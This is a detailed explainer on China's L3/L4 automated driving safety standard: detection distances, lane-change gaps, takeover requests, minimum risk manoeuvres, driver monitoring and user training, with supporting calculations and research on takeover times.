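When the system's perception weakens, its response depends on what it can still detect. *中国L3/L4自动驾驶新国标具体要求有哪些？* (2026), an explainer on Sina Auto, lists slowing down, switching off and a fallback as the strategies a manufacturer must prepare. For example, a car that lost only its right-hand camera could stop changing lanes to the right and continue at a lower speed.

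If the core computer of an L3 car fails, the failure is too severe to leave time for a takeover request, so the 2024 version allows the system to skip the request and begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. The car must still be able to steer and brake, so the manufacturer has to build in backup equipment and justify it in the safety case.

### Leaving the design operating conditions

The system must continuously check whether its design operating conditions still hold, and respond when they are about to lapse or have lapsed. For a planned takeover event, such as the end of a motorway, an L3 system can ask the driver to take over in good time.

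Fog banks and unannounced roadworks come with much less warning. A car that detects a closed lane 130 m ahead at 120 km/h reaches it in 3.9 seconds. The 2024 version gives an L3 driver at least ten seconds to respond before the minimum risk manoeuvre begins, and the car would cover 333 m in that time. The system therefore has to brake and handle the first part of the roadworks itself, even if roadworks lie outside its operating conditions. Manufacturers have to design it to remain competent just beyond those conditions.

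Maps and wireless warnings can give the system information about the road beyond its sensors' range. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a version of the UN's guidance on its automated driving rules circulated in November 2026 accepts that a system may combine live sensor data with context such as maps. But a map cannot show that a road crew closed a lane ten minutes ago unless somebody has reported it.

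The 2024 version also requires the system to check that the wipers, demister and lights are in a suitable state when a person resumes driving. A car with sensors on its roof might drive well even when the windscreen is too fogged for a person to see through.

### How far an L3 motorway system must see

The annex for L3 systems on motorways and urban expressways sets minimum detection distances. According to the Sina Auto explainer, the June draft requires the system to detect at least 50 m ahead at speeds up to 60 km/h and at least 130 m ahead at 120 km/h, with the distance rising linearly in between. The system must also cover at least 9 m to each side, measured from the vehicle's centre line. The explainer comes from a self-published motoring account that also says the draft contains liability rules, which a vehicle safety standard does not set, so its figures are less reliable than the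 official text would be.

For a speed *v* in km/h between 60 and 120, the forward distance in metres is:

*R* = 50 + (4/3)(*v* − 60)

The table compares this distance with the distance a car needs to stop when braking at a steady 5 m/s². The last column shows how much time the system has to detect a stationary obstacle and start braking.

| Speed | Minimum detection distance | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Distance left | Time left |
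|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 28 m | 22 m | 1.3 s |
| 80 km/h | 77 m | 49 m | 27 m | 1.2 s |
| 100 km/h | 103 m | 77 m | 26 m | 0.9 s |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 111 m | 19 m | 0.6 s |

The time left shrinks as speed rises because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the required detection distance grows only in proportion to it. At 120 km/h, the 0.6 seconds left is about half the 1.15 seconds that the first UN model driver takes before braking begins. A system as slow as that driver would have 92 m left and would need to brake at about 6 m/s². The draft's distance is therefore enough for firm braking only if the system reacts faster than a person.

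UN Regulation No. 157 classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The figure there marks where ordinary braking ends. It is neither the minimum that the brakes must achieve nor a limit on emergency braking, and a modern car on a dry road can manage 8 m/s² or more. China's drafters consulted the UN regulation, so the 5 m/s² in their annex probably has the same meaning.

The UN regulation sets detection distances of 46 m at speeds up to 60 km/h, 60 m at 80 km/h, 90 m at 100 km/h and 130 m at 120 km/h. These are close to the distance a vehicle travels in half a second plus the distance it needs to brake at 5 m/s². The Chinese draft matches the UN figure at 120 km/h but requires 17 m more at 80 km/h and 13 m more at 100 km/h.

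A car that meets the minimum can still be unsafe at 120 km/h in some conditions. On a wet road where the tyres allow only 3.9 m/s² of braking, a car with a sensor range of 130 m and a reaction time of half a second can stop in time only from about 108 km/h or less. If dirt on a sensor cuts the range to 100 m, the draft's formula gives a maximum speed of 97.5 km/h. The system must work out such limits itself and slow down.

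An attentive person on a clear day also sees much further than 130 m. A driver who notices the brake lights of a queue half a kilometre ahead lifts off the accelerator and may never need to brake. A system with the minimum range would detect the queue later and brake firmly, with traffic close behind it. It could satisfy the annex and still fall short of the competent and attentive driver, so manufacturers have good reason to fit sensors with more range than the annex requires.

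The 9 m reach to each side makes sense on a motorway with 3.75 m lanes. The far edge of the next lane is about 5.6 m from the centre of a car in the middle of its lane, so 9 m covers the neighbouring lane and most of the one beyond it. The extra reach helps when two cars head for the same empty lane from opposite sides.

### Changing lanes in front of faster traffic

Chinese traffic rules forbid a driver who changes lanes from affecting the normal progress of vehicles already in the new lane. People understand this well enough, but software needs a definition of how much braking by the other car counts as an effect. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrite the rules for motorway lane changes in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for stating exactly what must be true and for how long, in *Evaluation, Optimization, Verification of Traffic Rules for Automated Vehicles*. They note that even rules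 in this form may keep vague terms and lack the necessary numbers.

The June draft supplies one of those numbers. According to the Sina Auto explainer, an ordinary lane change must not force the car behind to brake harder than 3 m/s². UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, uses the same limit for automatic lane changes and has a formula for the gap needed at the start:

*S* = 0.4(*v*ᵣ − *v*) + (*v*ᵣ − *v*)² / (2 × 3) + 1 × *v*

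Here *v* is the speed of the car changing lanes and *v*ᵣ the speed of the car approaching from behind, both in metres per second. The first term covers the 0.4 seconds assumed to pass between the start of the manoeuvre and the other driver beginning to brake. The second is how much the gap shrinks while that driver slows at 3 m/s². The last leaves a one-second gap between the cars.

Suppose the system is driving at 120 km/h and another car approaches at 150 km/h, 30 km/h above the limit. The three terms are 3.3 m, 11.6 m and 33.3 m, so the system needs a gap of about 48 m. The one-second gap at the end makes up most of that. If the other driver took a second longer to react, the system would need 57 m.

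The required gap grows quickly as the car's starting speed falls. A car stuck behind a lorry at 80 km/h needs 93 m to pull out in front of the same approaching car. Its rear sensors must detect cars at least that far back, because the system cannot rule out a speeding car beyond their range. With only 60 m of rear range, the car would have to reach about 105 km/h before moving over, or stay behind the lorry. The approaching driver is breaking the law by speeding, but the system must allow for this, as a competent driver would.

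Under Regulation No. 79, a lane change may add no more than 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration to that caused by the road's curve. Moving smoothly across a 3.75 m lane within that limit takes nearly five seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 160 m. Traffic can change a lot in that time, so the system must keep checking the gap and be able to abandon the lane change and return to its lane. A bus with standing passengers would have to change lanes more gently.

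### The rumour of a lidar mandate

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. The industry has long disputed whether automated cars need it, partly because of its cost. Soon after the June draft came out, a claim spread online that the draft had settled the dispute. As Ian (2026) describes it in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, the claim was that L3 cars would need cameras and radar, L4 cars would need cameras, radar and lidar, and camera-only designs would be banned.

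Yu Tao, a vice president of the carmaker XPeng, said publicly on 20 June that the draft did not mention lidar and that it defined the level of safety a system must reach, leaving the engineering to manufacturers. XPeng stood to benefit from that reading because it had dropped lidar from its newer cars. But Ian also reports that the draft specifies no sensor hardware, and that a camera-only vehicle can gain approval if it passes the full set of simulation, track and road tests.

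The rumour probably began as an engineering argument that people shortened to "L4 needs lidar" as they repeated it. The Sina Auto explainer, published a week after Yu's rebuttal, calls the lidar mandate a misreading, but argues that meeting the safety targets in practice requires two kinds of sensor for L3 and a third, such as lidar, for L4.

The standard does not require a particular type of sensor, which has practical advantages. Sensors improve faster than a ministry can revise a mandatory standard, so a rule requiring lidar might protect it even after something cheaper had overtaken it. Manufacturers could also cite the lidar as proof of safety, however badly the software used it. But without a required sensor, much more depends on the tests. A laboratory that tested only on clear days and with large targets could approve systems that fail on dark, wet nights.

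### What the figures mean for camera-only cars

A forward camera with 3,840 pixels across a 30-degree view would show a car 130 m away about 100 pixels wide, which is ample for recognition, so resolution is not the main difficulty. The same camera with a 120-degree lens would show the car only about 25 pixels wide, so a camera-only design needs at least one long-range camera with a narrow field of view.

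Judging speed at that distance is harder. As the system approaches a stationary car at 120 km/h, the car's image grows by less than three pixels in the first tenth of a second. The software may need several frames to confirm that the car is stationary, and at the draft's minimum range it has only 0.6 seconds before it must brake. Radar measures closing speed directly from the reflected signal's change in frequency. A camera-only car can make up for the lack of radar by detecting objects well beyond 130 m.

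Darkness is the more serious problem, because cameras need light from another source. Dipped headlights might show an unlit obstacle only 60 m ahead. By the draft's formula, that distance is enough for about 67 km/h, far below motorway speed. The manufacturer could use main beams that dim only around other vehicles, limit the speed at night, or restrict the function to daylight. The test result would also depend on the laboratory's choice of target, since a black tyre lying on the road is harder to detect in the dark than a car with its tail lights on.

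The Sina Auto explainer also argues that a single type of sensor cannot be enough, because low sun and heavy rain can stop cameras from seeing properly. This is too strong for L3, because a manufacturer can exclude heavy rain from the operating conditions and have the system hand over to the driver when the rain starts, provided the system copes safely during the handover. The argument is stronger for L4, because nobody is there to take over and a sudden downpour can obscure every camera's view at once. The manufacturer of a camera-only L4 car would need to show that the car can still reach a safe place and stop when its cameras detect very little.

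## Handing control to a person, and stopping when nobody takes it

When an L3 system can no longer continue, it can hand the driving to the person behind the wheel. The safety of this handover depends on how much time the person gets and what the car does if nobody responds. The most detailed published rules on both points are in the 2024 recommended standard. Internet Info Agency reported that the June 2026 draft kept the same basic sequence, in which the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take control. But LexisNexis China lists driver monitoring among the parts that the drafters revised, so the 2024 wording on it may not have survived.

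### A takeover at the end of a motorway

Suppose an L3 car is travelling at 120 km/h towards the end of the stretch of motorway where its system works. The car's map shows where the stretch ends, so this is a planned takeover event. *GB/T 44721-2024* requires the system to request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the stretch ends if the driver doesn't respond.

The request starts with a light signal that shows the driver what to do, accompanied by a sound, a vibration or both. Within a reasonable time, the system must escalate the request by adding a continuous or pulsing vibration, for instance in the seat, and keep it at that level until the request ends. The 2024 text sets no limit in seconds for this step. Press accounts of the June draft put the limit at four seconds, the same as in UN Regulation No. 157.

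The system performs the whole dynamic driving task while the request is active. It may slow the car but must not stop it, except in special circumstances declared by the manufacturer. Once the driver is holding the wheel and concentrating on the road, the system releases control and signals that it has done so.

If the driver does nothing, the minimum risk manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the request. In the 2024 text, the ten seconds run only to the start of the manoeuvre, and the car then needs more road to stop. The table assumes braking at 4 m/s², the most the UN regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre. Press accounts of the June draft, however, describe a request at least ten seconds ahead, which could suggest that the motorway may end at the tenth second.

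| Time after the request | Distance covered | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The system issues the request |
| 4 s | 133 m | Latest time for escalation, as reported from the June draft |
| 10 s | 333 m | Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 18.3 s | 472 m | The car is stationary |

For a speed *v* in metres per second and steady braking *a*, the distance needed is:

*D* = 10*v* + *v*² / 2*a*

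With gentler braking of 2 m/s², the car in the example would need 611 m. The system can shorten the distance by slowing down during the request. If the car slows from 120 to 80 km/h over the ten seconds, it covers 278 m in that time and needs another 62 m to stop at 4 m/s², or 340 m in all.

### Why sensors alone cannot give enough notice

The reported minimum detection distance at 120 km/h is 130 m, which a car at that speed could cover before the four-second limit for escalating the request. By the formula above, a car with a 130 m sensor range can give a driver the full ten seconds and still stop before a fixed obstacle only at about 41 km/h or less.

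A timely takeover request at motorway speed therefore depends on maps, forecasts and wireless warnings. If a forecast shows heavy rain on the route, for instance, the system can hand over several minutes earlier, on a quiet, dry stretch. MIIT put a recommended standard for wireless warning systems out for final review in November 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, but the standard would not require carmakers to install them.

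When no such information arrives, the event is unplanned. The 2024 standard gives temporary roadworks and disappearing lane markings as examples, and requires the system to issue the request as soon as it detects them. The system must still handle the hazard itself while the request is active, and the driver then takes over the journey.

A crash in March 2025 shows what can happen without such a rule. A Xiaomi SU7 using a Level 2 system approached roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province at 116 km/h and hit a concrete barrier, killing three people. According to Xiaomi, the driver took control about a second after the car's warning, and the car crashed two to four seconds after the warning. A Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, but a Level 3 driver doesn't have to, so a warning that short would be useless for handing over control.

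The 2024 standard also covers events for which a manufacturer cannot guarantee a person enough time to take over. The manufacturer must declare these events and justify the declaration. When one occurs, the system must start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, without issuing a takeover request. A crash that suddenly blocks every lane is a plausible example. This rule stops manufacturers from designing systems that hand the hardest situations to a person who has too little time to respond.

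### Monitoring the driver

The final standard requires L3 systems to monitor whether drivers are ready and able to take over, according to China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the 2024 standard, the driver must be in the driving seat, belted and capable of driving before the system can be switched on. That standard also requires the system, while active, to judge the driver's capability by at least two effective indicators, such as the state of the eyes, movements of the head or body, or specific actions on the controls.

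Using two indicators makes it less likely that one bad reading will lead to a wrong assessment of the driver. Dark glasses can hide the eyes from a camera, and a driver can fall asleep with a hand resting on the wheel. If the system determines that the driver could not take over, it must immediately give a warning that is easy to distinguish from its other signals. If the warning has had no effect after a set time, the system issues a takeover request. Unfastening the seat belt also triggers a takeover request, because the conditions for switching the system on must still be met while it is driving.

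The 2024 text requires only that the system repeat its judgement of whether the driver is available at reasonable intervals. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a driver counts as unavailable unless two indicators have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds, and the warning may last at most 15 seconds before the system requests that the driver take over. If a driver falls asleep at 120 km/h just after both indicators have given a positive reading, 30 seconds may pass before the warning starts, followed by 15 seconds of warning, ten seconds of request and about eight seconds of braking. The car would stop just over a minute after the driver fell asleep, almost two kilometres further on.

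That delay is acceptable on an open road because the system is still driving. It becomes a problem if something else goes wrong within the same minute, because the system then has nobody to hand control to. A shorter interval would reduce this risk but would also cause more false warnings for drivers who are just sitting still, and people learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

The monitoring can also establish that a driver is awake and present, but not how long the driver would need to take over safely. Both indicators may be positive for a person absorbed in a film, who has open eyes, moves now and then and could take the wheel.

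### Steering, braking and switching off

The driver can take over without waiting for a request. The 2024 standard requires a dedicated way to switch the system off that remains visible to the user. It also allows the driver to make the system exit by steering, or by braking or accelerating, but the pedals have this effect only if the driver is also holding the wheel.

The condition about the wheel prevents the car from being left with nobody steering, which would happen if a driver whose hands were off the wheel pressed the brake and the system shut down completely. On a motorway bend with a radius of 650 m, a car travelling straight at 120 km/h would move about 0.85 m towards the outside in one second. A car 1.9 m wide in the centre of a 3.75 m lane has only 0.93 m to spare on each side.

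One reason to intervene is "phantom braking", in which the system mistakes a shadow or an overhead bridge for an obstacle and brakes hard. Bridging News, a Chongqing outlet, names this as a particular risk of L3. A driver who is watching the road might press the accelerator at once, but one who is reading has to look up and check that the road is clear, and by then the car may have slowed considerably with traffic behind it.

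The text translated by Code of China lets the system delay or suppress its response to a driver's action if that action creates a critical risk of collision. For example, a driver who wakes in alarm might pull the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. The manufacturer must clearly define the conditions under which the system can delay or suppress its response, and the car must show the driver when it is doing so.

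This power could also cause harm. If a driver swerves to avoid an object that the sensors missed, the system might suppress a manoeuvre that would have prevented a crash. Limiting suppression to imminent collisions reduces this risk but cannot remove it. A laboratory could test for it by having a driver steer round an object that the system detects poorly.

When the system exits, it must not switch off emergency functions, so automatic emergency braking remains available to a driver who has just taken over. It must also not automatically activate a Level 2 assistance system, because the car might then continue to steer itself and the driver might believe that the Level 3 system was still active.

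### Failures that allow the system to skip the request

The system must immediately request a takeover after most faults that affect it. But after a severe failure of the ADS or the vehicle, the 2024 standard permits the system to begin the minimum risk manoeuvre without a request.

A burst tyre, for example, is a severe vehicle failure that pulls the car to one side, and holding it straight takes small, quick corrections. A driver who had been reading would have to look up, take the wheel and make those corrections within a second or two. A system that is already steering and still works has a better chance of keeping the car in its lane while it slows down.

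A manufacturer doesn't have to use this permission and can design the system to issue a request even after a severe failure. That may make sense if a backup computer can drive for another half minute, since the driver could then take over and drive to the next exit. The 2024 standard also lets manufacturers declare other safe ways for the system to exit after a severe failure. This exception is broad, and its safety depends on how closely inspectors examine the declared method.

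### Where the car should stop

The minimum risk manoeuvre can begin after an unanswered takeover request, a severe failure or an event that the manufacturer has declared too sudden for a handover. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. If nobody does, it ends only when the car has stopped.

The February 2026 draft required more than slowing down in lane. According to Sidley, whose lawyers worked from an AI-generated translation, an L3 system must be able to change lanes when the user cannot complete the takeover, and to move the car to a place where it can stop without obstructing traffic. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) presented this as the main news about the draft. Sun Hang's later description of the L3 target, a stop at the roadside clear of traffic, is consistent with this requirement.

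UN Regulation No. 157 was less demanding in its original form, under which the car slowed to a stop in its own lane. This is simple, because the system only has to keep steering and brake. But it leaves a stationary car, possibly with an unconscious person inside, on a motorway where others are travelling at 120 km/h. Chinese law requires drivers who break down on a motorway to place a warning sign at least 150 m behind the car and get the occupants off the carriageway. An unconscious driver can do neither, so the hazard lights are the only warning. The 2024 standard requires them to stay on even after the system has switched off.

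A car may need several hundred metres to reach the hard shoulder and stop. Suppose it is in the left-hand lane of three and has slowed to 80 km/h during the request. It needs three lane changes, counting the one onto the shoulder. If each takes three seconds of signalling and five seconds of movement, the car covers 533 m before it begins its final stop. Adding the 278 m travelled during the request and 62 m of braking brings the total to about 870 m. In a planned takeover, the system would have to issue its request that far before the end of the motorway or move to the right-hand lane beforehand.

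Changing lanes also requires equipment that some L3 cars could otherwise do without. A system designed only for traffic jams might never change lanes in ordinary use, but it would need side and rear sensors for this manoeuvre. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), a report on the motoring site paultan.org, observes that the draft brings L3 systems closer in capability to L4. An L3 manufacturer would have to work out how the car can reach a safe place without human help, which is much of the L4 problem, but only for the roads on which its system operates.

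The car has to be able to stop in its lane as a last resort. A tunnel or bridge may have no hard shoulder, heavy traffic may leave no gap, and the failure that triggered the manoeuvre may have disabled the sensors needed to change lanes. Moving to the shoulder with a failed rear radar could cause the crash the manoeuvre is meant to prevent. It is hard to judge how long the system should keep looking for a gap. Continuing at 60 km/h for another kilometre might bring the car to a lay-by, but with a failing power supply it might end in an uncontrolled stop.

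During the manoeuvre, the car must alert the people inside with a light and a sound or vibration, and in an L3 car these signals must differ from those of the takeover request. A driver who has just woken up can then tell that the car is already stopping.

### Switching off just before a crash

Critics of driver assistance have long suspected that some systems disengage just before an impact so that the company can say the driver was in control. Some of the evidence comes from a 2022 report by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot aborted control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the handover to help the driver. This does not show intent, since the software may also disengage because it can no longer interpret the scene.

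The 2024 standard largely rules this out for L3. Apart from the exception for severe failures, the system may exit only when the driver switches it off or takes control, when it confirms during a request or a minimum risk manoeuvre that the driver is holding the wheel and concentrating, or when the car has come to rest or reached its destination. An approaching collision is not one of these situations, so a system that detects one has to continue braking and steering.

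A driver's reflex can still leave the car under manual control at the moment of impact, even though the driver had no influence on the outcome. Someone who looks up half a second before a crash and wrenches the wheel has technically taken control, and the system may exit on that basis. Investigators therefore need the recorder's data for the preceding seconds as well as the system's state on impact. Traffic and product law determine which party is liable.

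### How people perform when they take over

According to Bridging News, the main objection to L3 is that a relaxed person can grab the wheel quickly but typically needs five to ten seconds to regain awareness of the situation and full control, while current L3 systems give only a few seconds of warning. It attributes the five to ten seconds to unnamed scientific studies, though the delay between grabbing the wheel and regaining awareness is well documented. The claim about short warnings does not fit the 2024 standard, whose ten-second minimum is at the top of that range.

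In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), people rode in a simulated automated car until a stationary obstacle blocked their lane. They received a takeover request either five or seven seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle. Drivers given five seconds intervened roughly a second sooner but generally drove worse, because they acted before they had properly assessed the traffic. Reaction time alone was therefore a poor measure of a successful takeover.

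Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, removed the time pressure by testing 26 drivers in a simulator with no emergency ahead. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and those occupied with another task were slower and varied more. Under the Chinese rule, the ten seconds would have run out before the slowest driver took over. If the car had then braked in lane from 120 km/h at 4 m/s², it would have been stationary for over seven seconds by the time that driver resumed control.

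*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of under three seconds. People responded more slowly when holding a device such as a phone, and faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Individual times also varied more when the average was longer. A rule based on the average driver would therefore give many people too little time in situations where drivers are slow, and the ten-second minimum is better understood as an allowance for slower drivers.

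The quality of driving takes longer to recover after the handover. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) compared simulator drivers whose automation switched off at regular intervals with drivers whose automation switched off once they had looked away from the road for some time. The first group, who could predict the change, looked at the road more steadily and steered better, but both groups needed around 35 to 40 seconds for their steering to settle. At 120 km/h, a car travels 1.2 to 1.3 km in that time.

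Drivers probably take over better in these experiments than they would in everyday use. Participants in a simulator know that a takeover is likely within the hour, while the owner of an L3 car may go for weeks without one. On the other hand, nobody can be hurt in a simulator, so some people may take less care than they would on a real road. The studies also tested many different warnings and traffic situations, and a result from one design does not transfer directly to a Chinese production car.

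The usual reply to the objection is that an L3 system must cope if the driver fails. This is a good answer when the driver does not respond, because the system keeps driving and then stops the car. It is less convincing when the driver responds quickly but drives badly. Once the driver steers firmly enough to make the system exit, the minimum risk manoeuvre is no longer available, and the car relies on its emergency functions and on a driver who may not yet have noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

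Manufacturers can reduce this risk most easily in planned takeovers. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds and needs another 40 to steer steadily will have covered about 1.4 km at 120 km/h. If the request comes 1.5 km before the end of the motorway, the unsteady period falls on a straight road rather than at the junction. The system could also slow down or increase its distance from the car ahead before handing over. In an unplanned takeover there may not be enough time or distance for this, and a system that deals with the hazard before handing over would protect the driver better than one that releases control at the first touch of the wheel.

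## What users must be told and taught

To prevent misuse, GB 44721-2026 has rules on how a driver switches the system on and off, how the car shows the system's state, and what the manufacturer must explain. A driver who has never heard of takeover requests may spend several of the ten seconds working out what the signal means, and one who misunderstands the system may be asleep when the signal comes.

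### Switching the system on

Zhang reports that the June 2026 draft requires a dedicated control for switching the system on and off. This makes a driver less likely to activate Level 3 by accident, or to press the Level 2 assistance button and then stop watching the road.

Pressing the control should have no effect unless the car meets certain conditions. Some concern the driver: the final standard requires L3 systems to check for a seated, belted and capable driver, and to reassess that capability at least every 30 seconds, as Sun Hang told Tang. The other conditions concern the car and its surroundings:

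- The road, weather and speed must lie within the design operating conditions.
- The system must have no fault that would stop it from performing the whole dynamic driving task.
- No software update may be under way, according to press accounts of the June draft. Halfway through an update, the car's computers may hold versions that nobody has tested together.

UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a working data recorder and a successful self-check. The system must be off whenever the driver starts the car, so the driver must choose to turn it on for each trip. A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would require manufacturers to prevent anyone from activating the system outside its operating conditions, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

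Automated driving can be a poor choice even when the car meets every condition for it. Suppose a driver turns on the system at 120 km/h with 2 km of suitable motorway left. If the car needs 472 m for an unanswered takeover request and a stop, as in the earlier example, the system must issue the request after about 46 seconds. The driver would gain less than a minute of free time before having to take over again, and steering can be unsteady after a handover. A manufacturer could avoid this by keeping the system unavailable when only a short stretch remains.

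### Showing that the system is ready, active or off

According to MIIT's announcement, the final standard sets rules for the signals that show whether the system is ready, is active or has exited. "Ready" and "active" are the easiest to confuse. A driver who mistakes "ready" for "active" and looks down for three seconds at 120 km/h travels 100 m with nobody driving.

In Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's L3 system, lights beside the steering wheel controls are white when the system is available and turquoise when it is driving. UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a signal, noticeable in the user's peripheral vision, that the system is driving, for example on the rim of the steering wheel.

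Zhang lists three general requirements for signals in the June draft. The intended user must be able to notice them in every operating state, they must be easy to understand and unambiguous, and they must combine light, sound and touch where necessary. The first requirement is demanding at L3 because a driver may be watching a film on the central screen with headphones on, so a small icon behind the steering wheel would not be enough to show that the system is about to exit. Blue-green exterior lamps, proposed separately, would inform other road users.

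Dashboard icons can be hard to understand even for people who are looking at them. In *Effects of Training and Display Content on Level 2 Driving Automation Interface Usability* (2020), Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes-Benz with Level 2 assistance, after giving half of them a short introduction to the icons. Many, including some who had received the introduction, did not realise when lane centring was temporarily inactive. Mistaking an inactive function for an active one would be more dangerous in a car whose driver is allowed to look away.

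### What the manufacturer must disclose

According to MIIT's announcement, manufacturers must tell users the level of automation, what the system can and cannot do, how it controls the car, and when the user's role changes. The June draft is more detailed, by Zhang's account. The table combines the two lists and adds an invented example for an L3 motorway system.

| Subject | What a manufacturer might write |
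|---|---|
| Automation level and the user's role | Level 3: you may stop watching the road while the system is active, but you must stay awake and take over when asked |
| Capabilities | The car keeps its lane, changes lanes and follows traffic at up to 120 km/h |
| Limits | The system does not work in heavy rain or on ordinary city streets |
| Switching on and off | Press the marked control when the light is white; turquoise means that the system is driving |
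| Takeover and intervention | Hold the wheel and look at the road when the signal starts; steering also ends automated driving |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | If you do not respond, the car moves to the roadside where possible and stops |
| Unavoidable collision | The car brakes as hard as possible and stays in its lane unless the next one is clear |

These disclosures are more useful when they are specific. A driver could act on "unavailable when the wipers run at full speed", but "may be limited in bad weather" is true of almost every car and does not help a driver decide whether to rely on the system in drizzle. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the draft traffic law would reinforce the duty by requiring manufacturers to disclose the operating conditions truthfully and to supply manuals and videos that owners can understand. The draft would also ban advertising that contradicts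 those conditions.

Accounts differ on whether the manual is enough. In Zhang's account of the June draft, manufacturers "shall also" (还应) provide the instructions in a publicly accessible way. MIIT's announcement of the final standard uses "may also" (还可) for the website, the in-car display and other channels. SESEC, however, summarises the rule as requiring manufacturers to use channels beyond the manual. The standard's wording decides the matter, but MIIT's phrase suggests that manufacturers can choose which channels to use.

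That choice matters most to people who do not yet own the car. A buyer comparing two models can read a public website but not a display in someone else's car. Public instructions would also help passengers, people who borrow or rent a car, and researchers checking whether a manufacturer's advertising matches its technical description.

The duty to inform users predates the standard. In 2021, MIIT released for comment a draft guide to market access for intelligent connected vehicles that required manufacturers to explain operating conditions, display signals, the driver's duties, and how to switch the system on and off. Its stated aim was to address differences between what people expect of a conventional car and how an automated one behaves.

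### The training check, step by step

MIIT says that the standard develops the requirements on user information and operating training further than the UN's global technical regulation does. Its announcement does not describe a procedure. Press accounts of the June draft do, and the steps and the 30-day interval below are the draft's:

1. Before the first use, the driver completes training, and the system stays unavailable until it has proof of this.
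2. Each time the car restarts, the system checks for that proof again.
3. After 30 days, or after a software update, the driver must renew the confirmation.

The requirement for proof of training addresses buyers who never open the manual. Even if a salesperson explains the system well, a buyer in a hurry may hear only that the car drives itself. If software blocks the function until the user is trained, the training is harder to skip.

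The check at restart can catch a change of driver only if the car can identify the driver. Suppose one partner completes the training and the other later drives the car. If the proof of training is linked to the car, the system will accept the untrained partner. Linking it to a personal account would allow the system to reject that partner, unless the couple share a phone key. Face recognition would be more reliable, and an L3 car may already have a suitable camera for driver monitoring, but the manufacturer would then have to store and protect biometric data.

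Used and rented cars raise the same problem. The draft traffic law would require manufacturers, or companies acting for them, to train "owners and managers" of automated vehicles, which leaves out many of the people who drive them. A check tied to each driver would cover more drivers than a lesson when the car is delivered.

Users need to renew their confirmation after a software update because the update may change what the system does, for example by raising its top speed or adding city expressways, so old training can become wrong. The 30-day interval guards against forgetting. How often users must confirm depends on when the 30 days start. If they run from the last confirmation, a daily commuter would confirm about twelve times a year. If they run from the last use of the system, that commuter might see the request only after updates, while somebody who drives on motorways only for holidays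 would see it before almost every trip.

### Two opposite mistakes

Users may mistake Level 2 for self-driving, or assume that Level 3 needs no driver at all. The draft mandatory Level 2 standard addresses the first mistake by stressing that drivers must remain actively engaged in driving, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026).

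Mu Zi blames marketing for this mistake. The article argues that unofficial labels such as "L2+" and "L2++" blur the boundary between assistance and automated driving, and that many users confuse the two, though it gives no figures. It also warns that drivers must not completely relax their observation of the road, even in a Level 3 car that meets the standard. This advice is cautious, but it is closer to the driver's duty at Level 2 than at Level 3, which shows how hard the boundary is to explain.

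Many owners will probably have both Level 2 and Level 3 in one car. On a trip that starts in the city, the car might offer Level 2 assistance as far as the motorway, Level 3 on the motorway, and Level 2 again after the exit. The steering wheel turns by itself throughout, but the driver's duty changes twice. The Level 2 standard has its own user-training requirements, according to AutoTechInsight, so manufacturers could teach the two roles together. Lessons that each cover only one level would leave out the moment when the driver has to start watching the road again.

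### Do names and explanations change what people believe?

Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer for China at the parts supplier Valeo, told Xiao and Ge that the standard's rules on interaction, monitoring and user notification can effectively prevent misuse. Research on drivers supports a more modest claim, and most of it concerns Level 2 systems outside China.

In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers what they thought would be safe while using Level 2 systems. Teoh told them only the product names. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other four names. Six per cent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot, compared with at most 3 per cent for the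 others.

These answers may reflect Tesla's fame as well as the word "Autopilot". A later survey by the same institute also suggests that names are only part of the explanation. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), in *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems*, questioned about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53 per cent were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name "Super Cruise" implies less automation than "Autopilot", but the system allows hands-free driving on mapped roads, and that daily experience may have shaped its users' beliefs more than the name. The users had also chosen their own cars, so the survey cannot separate the effect of each system from differences between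 the people who buy them.

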